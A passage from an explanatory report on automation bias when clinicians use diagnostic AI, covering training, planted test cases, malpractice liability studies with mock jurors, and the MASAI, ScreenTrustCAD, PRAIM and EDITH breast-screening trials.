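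### Does AI training help?

In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, training did not fully protect doctors from errors in AI advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

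The physicians who received error-free advice scored 85% on average, and those who received faulty advice scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). This figure averages over all six cases, so if the faulty advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it contained errors, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. A third group, untrained but given the same faulty advice, would have made that comparison possible.

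Simple warnings also seem to have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, mentions chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the videos about AI's pitfalls did not clearly reduce errors either.

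More specific training might work better. AuntMinnieEurope reports proposals to teach common AI failures and to discuss cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Pesapane would have radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where it tends to fail. This is practical, but the record would leave out cancers that both missed. He would also teach radiologists to notice when they are reading faster, though a timer may be more reliable, since he considers automation bias "invisible from the inside".

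### Planting test cases

A hospital could instead make unmarked cancers less rare by adding old cases to the reading list. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Evans and colleagues showed that a screening service can also add cases this way, but they added too few cancers to change how rare the disease was.

A screening service might read 20,000 mammograms a year, including 100 with cancer, of which the AI misses 20. If the service plants 100 old mammograms with cancers that the same software misses, its radiologists will encounter 120 unmarked cancers instead of 20, while their reading load will rise by only 0.5%.

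The service will also learn how often radiologists find cancers without a mark, which is the unknown *m* in the break-even rule. If they find 60 of the 100, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 10 points. The service could also tell each radiologist which planted cancers she missed, which she would otherwise learn late or never.

Nobody knows whether planting cases would restore a careful search. It would raise the overall share of mammograms with cancer from 0.5% to about 1%, far below the 50% at which radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues did much better. Radiologists might also recognise the planted mammograms by their age or missing history and take extra care only with those. The service would have to remove every planted case before sending out biopsy invitations.

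Another possible remedy is to tell people they are missing more targets than they are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that such false feedback reduced the effect. The researchers chose plausible error rates and don't know whether people would believe more exaggerated ones. A hospital that lied to its radiologists about their mistakes could also lose their trust. Planted cases would let it give honest feedback instead.

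In an editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser recommends regularly testing the AI itself on a separate set of local cases. Such tests could show that a software update had made the AI worse, but they could not show that the radiologists had begun to search less.

### Periods of unaided reading

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes having operators occasionally do the automated task themselves as an established way to prevent complacency, and presents a computer model that reproduces the effect. A radiologist who reads without AI for a morning has to search the whole of each image, and may keep doing so when the AI's marks return.

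Doctors in the Polish study performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in these was still lower than before AI was introduced. Frequent practice without AI may not be enough to maintain detection if a doctor just waits for the AI's marks to come back, although busier clinics could also explain the lower rate.

Unaided reading also deprives some patients of the AI's help. If the service with 20,000 mammograms withheld the AI from 5% of them, that group would include about five women with cancer. AI raised sensitivity by 10 to 16 points in the earlier worked example, so the service would probably miss less than one additional cancer a year. It could avoid this by showing radiologists the AI's output after they record a first judgement, but they might search less carefully under that arrangement.

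## Records, blame and legal liability

A clinician may also follow an AI because she fears blame for overruling it. Suppose software flags a spot on a chest X-ray and the radiologist judges it harmless. If she is right, nobody is likely to look at the case again. If the spot is a tumour, the patient's lawyer may be able to show a court that the software found it and she dismissed it. Following a false flag would have led to an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in court. If the software had also missed the tumour, the lawyer would have no recorded disagreement to use against her.

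The review *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argues that juries already find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality once a lawyer has pointed it out. A stored AI finding of that abnormality adds evidence that it was detectable at the time.

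### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether such a record changes decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer.

The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw and heard "normal" or "abnormal" results from what they believed was a new AI program. The researchers had invented these results, of which 78 were correct, eight were false positives and four were false negatives. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that the results would not be kept. In the last session, they said the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious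 area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

One radiologist suspected that the researchers were studying his or her behaviour, so the researchers analysed only the other five. The table covers the 12 X-rays for which the AI result was wrong and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | False negatives (4 X-rays with cancer) | False positives (8 X-rays without cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) |
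| Result kept, no box | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9) | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8) |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1) | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2) |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6) | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8) |

The AI's wrong results clearly misled the radiologists. They ordered more scans when the AI raised a false alarm and fewer when it missed a cancer, so a general change in their willingness to order scans can't explain both.

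The effect of the record is much less certain. When the radiologists believed the result would be deleted, false positives were 5.5 percentage points lower (p = 0.03). With five radiologists each reading eight X-rays, that is a difference of about two readings out of 40. False negatives were 6.3 points lower, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Even if both differences are real, they offset only about a fifth of the increase in errors that came with wrong AI results.

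The box reduced false negatives compared with the same condition without it (p = 0.04), but the fall in false positives could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The box session always came last, after the radiologists had read every X-ray three times, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with an AI's recorded result seems legally safer. This could explain why radiologists ordered unnecessary scans after a false alarm. It explains missed cancers less well, because a radiologist who suspects a tumour after the AI reports "normal" takes little legal risk by ordering a scan. The radiologists may simply have taken a result less seriously when they thought nobody would keep it. They also knew that no patient could sue them, so the experiment may have understated the effect of a real record.

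A hospital that deleted AI results to protect its radiologists' independence would lose the evidence it needs to detect drift and investigate mistakes. Hiding each result until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion would preserve both the independence and the evidence.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a patient or a patient's family suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and lung cancer for the other 682.

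The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing about AI, two read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and two read that the AI had found it. Within each pair, one group was also given an error rate. For the AI that had missed the abnormality, this was a false omission rate of 1%, meaning that 1 in 100 scans the AI clears is abnormal. For the AI that had found it, the error rate was a false discovery rate of 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flags are normal.

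Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
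| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When a radiologist missed a brain bleed, the defence was significantly weaker if an AI had found it (p = 0.01 compared with no AI), but not significantly stronger if the AI had missed it too (p = 0.33). Giving the AI's error rate helped the defence considerably in the brain-bleed case, but the differences in the cancer case were small enough to be due to chance.

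Bernstein, who also worked on this study, thinks people treat AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% rate better than the 1% rate, which makes the AI sound very accurate. With the 1% rate, jurors may have concluded that a bleed must have been hard to see if such accurate software missed it.

Both rates depend on how common the disease is. If 1% of scanned patients have a bleed, software that clears everyone has a false omission rate of 1%. In the earlier screening example with the higher threshold, the software had a false discovery rate of 92%, even though it caught most cancers. A lawyer could therefore make the same software look excellent or poor by choosing which rate to present.

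### One reading or two

The researchers next tested whether the workflow matters. Their preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes an experiment with 282 participants, which they later published in *Nature Health* (2026). In the scenario, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding more dangerous and suffered irreversible brain damage.

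In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the double-reading version (p = 0.0002).

These figures are close to those for the brain bleed in the earlier experiment, where 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and 56.3% did when there was no AI. Reading the scan alone first may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments had different participants.

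The benefit of two readings is surprising because the second radiologist made the same mistake twice, once after a warning. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that an independent first opinion showed that the bleed was hard to see, but the researchers did not study the reasons. The double reading changed the number of readings and their order relative to the AI's result. Separating these effects would require a third version in which the radiologist read twice after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would help if the AI had missed the bleed too.

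### Agreeing with the AI to avoid blame

Together, the mock-jury results give radiologists a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they think the flags are wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and that healthcare costs rise.

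Following the AI may protect clinicians in treatment decisions as well. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had chosen a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, either following or rejecting the AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

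| | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI advised it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI advised against it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, AI advised it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, AI advised against it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. Among American adults, the AI's support added 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it added 0.76 points for the non-standard dose, and the smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries decide for themselves between competing experts. The penalty for overruling an AI may therefore also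 exist in countries without juries. But every average was above the middle of the scale, so it is unclear how many verdicts the AI's advice would change.

The 2026 mock-jury study gives hospitals a different incentive, which is to have radiologists read twice and document it. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice must weigh the lower legal risk against the longer reading time. Hospitals should also ask whether patients benefit. In the veterinary study, radiologists who decided first rarely changed their answers, although the AI was probably right in most disagreements. Double reading could therefore make missed findings easier to defend without reducing their number.

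Written explanations can also help, but if a hospital requires them only when clinicians overrule the AI, agreeing with it becomes easier. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to document reasons for following AI recommendations as well as for overriding them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study of 20 British professionals, two thought AI could help them justify decisions on record, while three worried about the legal consequences of not following its advice.

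### What mock juries cannot show

The percentages from these experiments do not estimate a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. Participants read a short description in which harm had already happened. They did not hear witnesses or lawyers, and the published descriptions mention no discussion among jurors. In a real case, the patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm, which Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State.

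A study of jurors also can't show how clinicians behave. Clinicians may not know what jurors think, or may care more about the patient than about an unlikely lawsuit. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the AI but soon became comfortable overruling it. They knew the patient's history and could see earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray in isolation. In Aberdeen, arbiters overruled nearly all of the AI's flags, so the prospect of a visible disagreement does not always lead to defensive agreement.

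Complaints to regulators are still rare. Patient Safety Learning reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints alleging inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. These figures do not show how many complaints, if any, concerned a doctor who had overruled an AI.

### Who is responsible when the AI replaces a reader

When two people clear a mammogram and a cancer appears later, an investigator can ask both why they missed it. If an AI has replaced one of them, the investigator can question only the other. The hospital also has to explain why it chose the AI and how it monitored the AI's performance, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect.

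According to NHS Resolution, patients are far more likely to bring a negligence claim against the NHS organisation that treated them than against the AI's developer. It advises organisations to set out in their contracts how they would recover money from the manufacturer. Its schemes cover care that involves AI, but a claimant may question whether the hospital used the software in line with its regulatory approval. A hospital could find it hard to defend using a concurrent reading aid to replace a reader.

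NHS Resolution also says that AI should support clinical judgement rather than substitute for it "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", and that clinicians should always check its results before deciding. This advice is hard to apply when AI replaces a human reader. If a human and an AI independently clear a mammogram, the human has examined the images but may never see the AI's result. If the AI clears it alone, no clinician has checked the images or the result. The guidance has no separate rule for either arrangement.

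Replacing a reader with AI can also leave a record of disagreement. In routine care, dismissed flags like those on women with cancer in the London study could resemble the cases the mock jurors judged. But the AI in that study had often marked the wrong place, so a court would need to see the mark, not just know that the AI had raised a flag.

Professional bodies and insurers don't want clinicians to bear all the liability. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* warns that British doctors could be wholly liable for following a wrong AI suggestion. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, also fears that doctors who reject a suggestion could be accused of negligence if it later proves appropriate. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, it describes the doctor who follows bad advice as a potential "liability sink".

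In an issue brief, the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, as reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). When AI replaces a reader, that would often be the developer or the hospital, since the remaining radiologist does not choose the software or its threshold.

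Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He sees signs of change in Utah, which is considering shared liability and where Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals, has taken out malpractice insurance. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

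## AI in place of one human reader in breast screening

Some of the largest tests of AI as a replacement for a human reader come from breast screening. The most discussed studies are MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany. MASAI is the only one in which most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, though summaries often describe all three as "AI-supported screening".

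### What the AI replaced

In MASAI, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more out of 10, so it triaged all the mammograms and was also a concurrent reader for some.

The press has described this role in terms that suggest an addition to the usual readers, although most women in the AI group had one fewer human reader. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* takes its title from a radiation oncologist's phrase, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) calls the AI "adjunctive".

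*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a single Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman. During the meeting, they could see the AI's scores and its outlines of suspicious areas.

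The researchers then calculated what would have happened if only the first radiologist and the AI had read the images. The hospital kept both radiologists, though people often cite the study as a test of replacing one. The first radiologist always knew that a colleague would read the same case.

PRAIM, the German study whose alerts were mentioned earlier, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so the AI replaced neither of them. For each case, each radiologist chose between an ordinary viewer and one with AI. The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" before the radiologist opened them. Its only other AI output was the "safety net", the study's name for alerts on mammograms the radiologist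 had cleared.

The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in that group, only one reader used it.

| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers before any consensus meeting | One for most women, two for a score of 10 | Two | Two |
| AI output during the first reading | Marks on mammograms scoring 8 or more | None | "Normal" tags on some mammograms |
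| What the AI could do without a human | Set the number of readers | Send a case to a consensus meeting | Ask a reader to reconsider |
| Basis of the comparison | Random assignment | Different combinations of readers for the same women | Radiologists' choice of viewer |

### Results for the programmes

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports MASAI's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round. The table combines results from HealthDay (2026) with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

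| | AI group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had set out to test whether AI was worse by more than a fixed margin, and it was not.

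The workload figure comes from the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), which covered 80,033 women. The AI group needed 44% fewer screen readings than the standard group. If every woman in the standard group had two readings, roughly one woman in eight in the AI group still had two. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

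Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding about 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, and little of it from having 11 fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Given the reported sensitivities, screening must have found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. This matches the detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper.

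In total, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so the standard group probably had about 65 that nobody had yet diagnosed. Some may appear at a later screening. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis, which doesn't benefit the woman.

MASAI used one type of mammography machine and one AI system in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the results may not apply to less experienced radiologists.

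ScreenTrustCAD compared four combinations of readers.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women sent to consensus | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9% more). Pairing a radiologist with AI sent 21% more women to consensus but led to 4% fewer recalls, because radiologists at the consensus meetings dismissed most of the extra flags. The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since radiologists still decided at the meeting whether to recall a woman the AI had flagged.

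The study counted cancers found within three months of screening, so its first results cannot show how many cancers each combination missed. All 11 radiologists worked at the same hospital and had a median of 17 years' experience. Lunit, which makes the AI, helped fund the study.

In PRAIM, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would never become dangerous, so some of the increase may again be overdiagnosis.

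Radiologists in the study by Eisemann and colleagues could choose which viewer to use, and this biased the comparison in a way the researchers had not expected. Some radiologists read all the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as a zoom function that the AI viewer lacked at first. This left more cancers in the control group, which would have made the AI look worse. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that had similar chances of ending up in either group. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, but only random assignment could rule out remaining bias of this kind.

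### Did the readers know the AI's opinion?

In MASAI, radiologists who knew the rule could tell that an unmarked mammogram probably had a low score and that nobody else would read it. They had reason to search less because of the low score, but also to search more carefully because no colleague would read the mammogram. The trial's totals cannot separate these two influences, and neither can the 44% reduction in readings, which doesn't measure how long radiologists spent on them.

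The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's output during their first reading, so its marks could not direct their search. They may still have searched differently because they knew the AI was reading too. The researchers did not compare the radiologists' performance during the study with their performance before it.

PRAIM provides the most direct evidence. The median reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Readers could also open a list of only "normal" mammograms and read them in sequence. But the mammograms tagged "normal" were probably also easier for people to read. The researchers could not time readings in the ordinary viewer, so they do not know how long the same mammograms would have taken without a tag.

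Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags "may exploit automation bias" to prevent unnecessary recalls. This unusual argument treats automation bias as useful where the AI is nearly always right. The AI also analysed the control group's mammograms, which allows a rough check. The table compares the mammograms that the AI classified as normal in each group.

| Mammograms the AI classified as normal | AI group | Control group |
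|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers in the AI group sent these mammograms to consensus as often as readers in the control group, so there is no sign in these figures that the tags discouraged them from raising suspicions. Yet they found only a little over half as many cancers per 10,000. One would expect this if they had searched less carefully and more of their suspicions had been wrong.

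But a difference of this size between 20 and 25 cancers could just about be due to chance. The figures are also unweighted, unlike the researchers' main results. Some control-group readers had seen the "normal" tag in their worklist and then chose the ordinary viewer, perhaps because something about the case worried them. The comparison justifies investigating complacency in PRAIM but is too weak to establish it.

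### Cases that only the AI flagged

A programme that replaces one reader with AI depends on how people treat the AI's flags. If a radiologist clears a mammogram and the AI flags it, a consensus meeting or an arbiter has to decide which reading to accept.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), examined these decisions for 54,991 of the women in the Stockholm study.

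| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

When only one reader had flagged a mammogram, the meetings recalled the woman three times as often if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. But recalls after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to reveal cancer. The pattern was similar when two readers had flagged the mammogram. The AI marked the right place in all 19 cancers that only it had flagged, whereas the AI in the London study had often marked the wrong place.

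According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers think their results suggest "differential reliance" on a colleague and on software. If so, radiologists relied too little on the AI, and the study underestimated the benefit of using it.

The high yield does not prove under-reliance, because the meetings may have been good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered, leaving 1,800 women who were nearly all healthy. Judging whether the radiologists should have recalled more women would require knowing how many of those 1,800 had cancer. If the meetings had recalled 14.2% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, they would have recalled about 180 more. About six of those 180 would need to have had cancer for the extra recalls to find cancer as often as recalls that followed a single radiologist's flag.

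Follow-up of interval cancers should help answer this. The researchers also acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, so a low recall rate does not necessarily reflect mistrust.

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already cleared it, but when only one radiologist had flagged it, the other radiologist and the AI had cleared it. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) suggest that the earlier human decisions "nudged" the meetings towards dismissing the AI, which is another reason not to blame mistrust of AI for the dismissals. If AI replaced one of the readers, only one radiologist would have cleared the mammogram, and the meeting might take the AI's flag more seriously.

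The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which also added AI to two readers, had almost the same recall rate (4.1%) and yield (20%) for women whom only the AI had flagged.

Radiologists in PRAIM were more receptive. In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms triggered the safety net, but it showed an alert for only 2,233 because readers had already judged many of them suspicious. The readers accepted 1,077 of these alerts, or 48%. The 73% rejection rate given earlier is too high because it includes alerts that no reader saw. After further discussion, radiologists recalled 541 of the women, and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues believe that radiologists would have missed all 204 cancers without the alerts, but the other reader might have flagged some of them.

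The higher acceptance rate does not show that German radiologists trusted AI more than Swedish ones. PRAIM's software issued alerts for only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, while the Stockholm software flagged 5.7%, so a German alert was more likely to be right. Accepting a German alert also only sent the case to a consensus meeting. German readers were reconsidering their own decisions, whereas the Stockholm meetings often included radiologists who had not read the case.

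### How good results can hide complacency

Good results for a screening programme are not strong evidence against complacency, because some careless reading might have little effect on them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if the software had cleared every mammogram tagged "normal" without a human reading. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. Recall would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

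The researchers did this calculation to estimate how much work automation could save, but it also shows what would have happened if readers had approved every "normal" tag without looking at the images. They would have ignored more than half of all mammograms, and the study's main results would have looked almost as good on detection and better on recall.

Part of the reason is that cancer is very rare among these women, so even a large fall in a reader's sensitivity affects few cases. The AI also finds more than enough cancers elsewhere to make up for the loss. A similar calculation is possible for MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the Swedish figure was similar, only about 13% of such cancers were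 among the women with one reader. If those readers missed a third of them through complacency, the programme would lose about 4% of its detectable cancers, which would be hard to notice in an overall increase of nearly 30%.

A newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers. That would leave half as many cancers for readers to miss in the remaining mammograms, but readers would see cancer even less often, which tends to make people miss a larger share.

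Interval cancers are a better test than detection because they include cancers that the readers missed. But they also include fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at screening, and the total doesn't show which reader's habits changed. MASAI's AI group had fewer interval cancers than the standard group, but careless reading could still have caused, for example, 10 of its roughly 82.

The consensus meetings can also hide changes in the first readings from a programme that looks only at its recall rate. In ScreenTrustCAD, the number of flagged mammograms rose by 21%, but the meetings dismissed enough of them that recalls fell by 4%.

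If MASAI's readers had become careless enough to raise interval cancers by half, the trial would almost certainly have detected it, so its results limit how large the harm could be. For a health service choosing between the two arrangements, the net result may matter more than how each reader behaves. But in the laboratory, readers miss far more cancers when AI fails to mark them, which becomes important if an update makes the software worse or a hospital with less experienced readers adopts it. Readers' habits can also change. Eisemann and colleagues describe PRAIM's data as coming from a "learning phase" and say radiologists may interact with the AI differently once they know it better.

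The Swedish researchers could look for complacency directly by running the AI on the standard group's old mammograms. They could then compare the AI group's single readers with the standard group's first readers on mammograms with the same score. Including the second readers would make the comparison unfair, because two people find more cancers than one even when nobody is complacent. If the single readers had lower sensitivity among women with low scores, that would suggest that the low score, or the absence of marks, had made them less careful.

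### The UK trial

A much larger trial, EDITH, has begun in the United Kingdom and is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. It was meant to start in April 2025 (BBC, *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*), but recruitment began only in November 2026, in Cambridge (NHS England, *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*).

University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes three randomly assigned groups:

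- In the first group, two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
- In the second, one expert reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers the expert might have missed.
- In the third, the AI reads first and rates the likelihood of cancer as high or low. One expert reads the mammogram if the likelihood is low and two read it if it is high. The experts know the AI's rating.

At least one person will look at every mammogram, and human arbiters will make the final decision in the usual way.

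The information for women presents the AI in the second group as a safety check on the expert's work, while the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes the same arrangement as "replacing the second reader with AI". Both descriptions are accurate, because the AI checks the expert's reading in place of a second person. It would be useful to know which description the readers themselves receive.

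The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH*, and the researchers will follow the women for four more years to count later cancers. They will also measure workload and ask screening staff how they feel about AI. Staff opinions measure trust rather than reliance, and the published outcomes do not include reading times, changes of mind or how often readers follow wrong AI output. A separate part of the trial will study accuracy by AI system and by group of women.

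Each centre may also have a short introductory period in which two experts read every mammogram and can consider the AI's result. This lets staff see some of the AI's mistakes before it takes over any readings, but if they see few, they could come to trust it too much. The AI may also flag cases at a different rate in live use. In an earlier test on current cases in London, the AI exceeded its target recall rate and the researchers had to adjust the study's criteria, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

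EDITH could still come close to the missing experiment on role framing. In the first and second groups, an expert reads the mammogram before any AI output exists. The main difference for that expert is whether a person or an AI will read it next. If the service records each first decision, the researchers can compare how many cancers the first readers catch and how many healthy women they flag in each group.

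The trial should be large enough to detect a fall in first readers' sensitivity. With three equal groups and a prevalence of 0.5%, each group would include about 1,100 women with cancer. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%. The chance would be somewhat lower if results vary greatly between readers. But the comparison requires first readers to know which group a woman is in before they read her mammogram. If the software does not show them the group, they will read both groups in the same way, and the trial will not measure any effect of having AI as the only other reader.

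## Dividing cases between the AI and the clinician

Clinicians who use an AI often do no better than the AI would have done alone, as in the veterinary study. A hospital that finds the same pattern could give some cases to the AI alone and others to clinicians alone, instead of having both work on every case. This can help only if the AI is better at some cases and clinicians at others, and the hospital can tell which are which before a clinician reads them.

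### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for dividing cases. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. They read some X-rays with no added information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding, but it received no clinical history.

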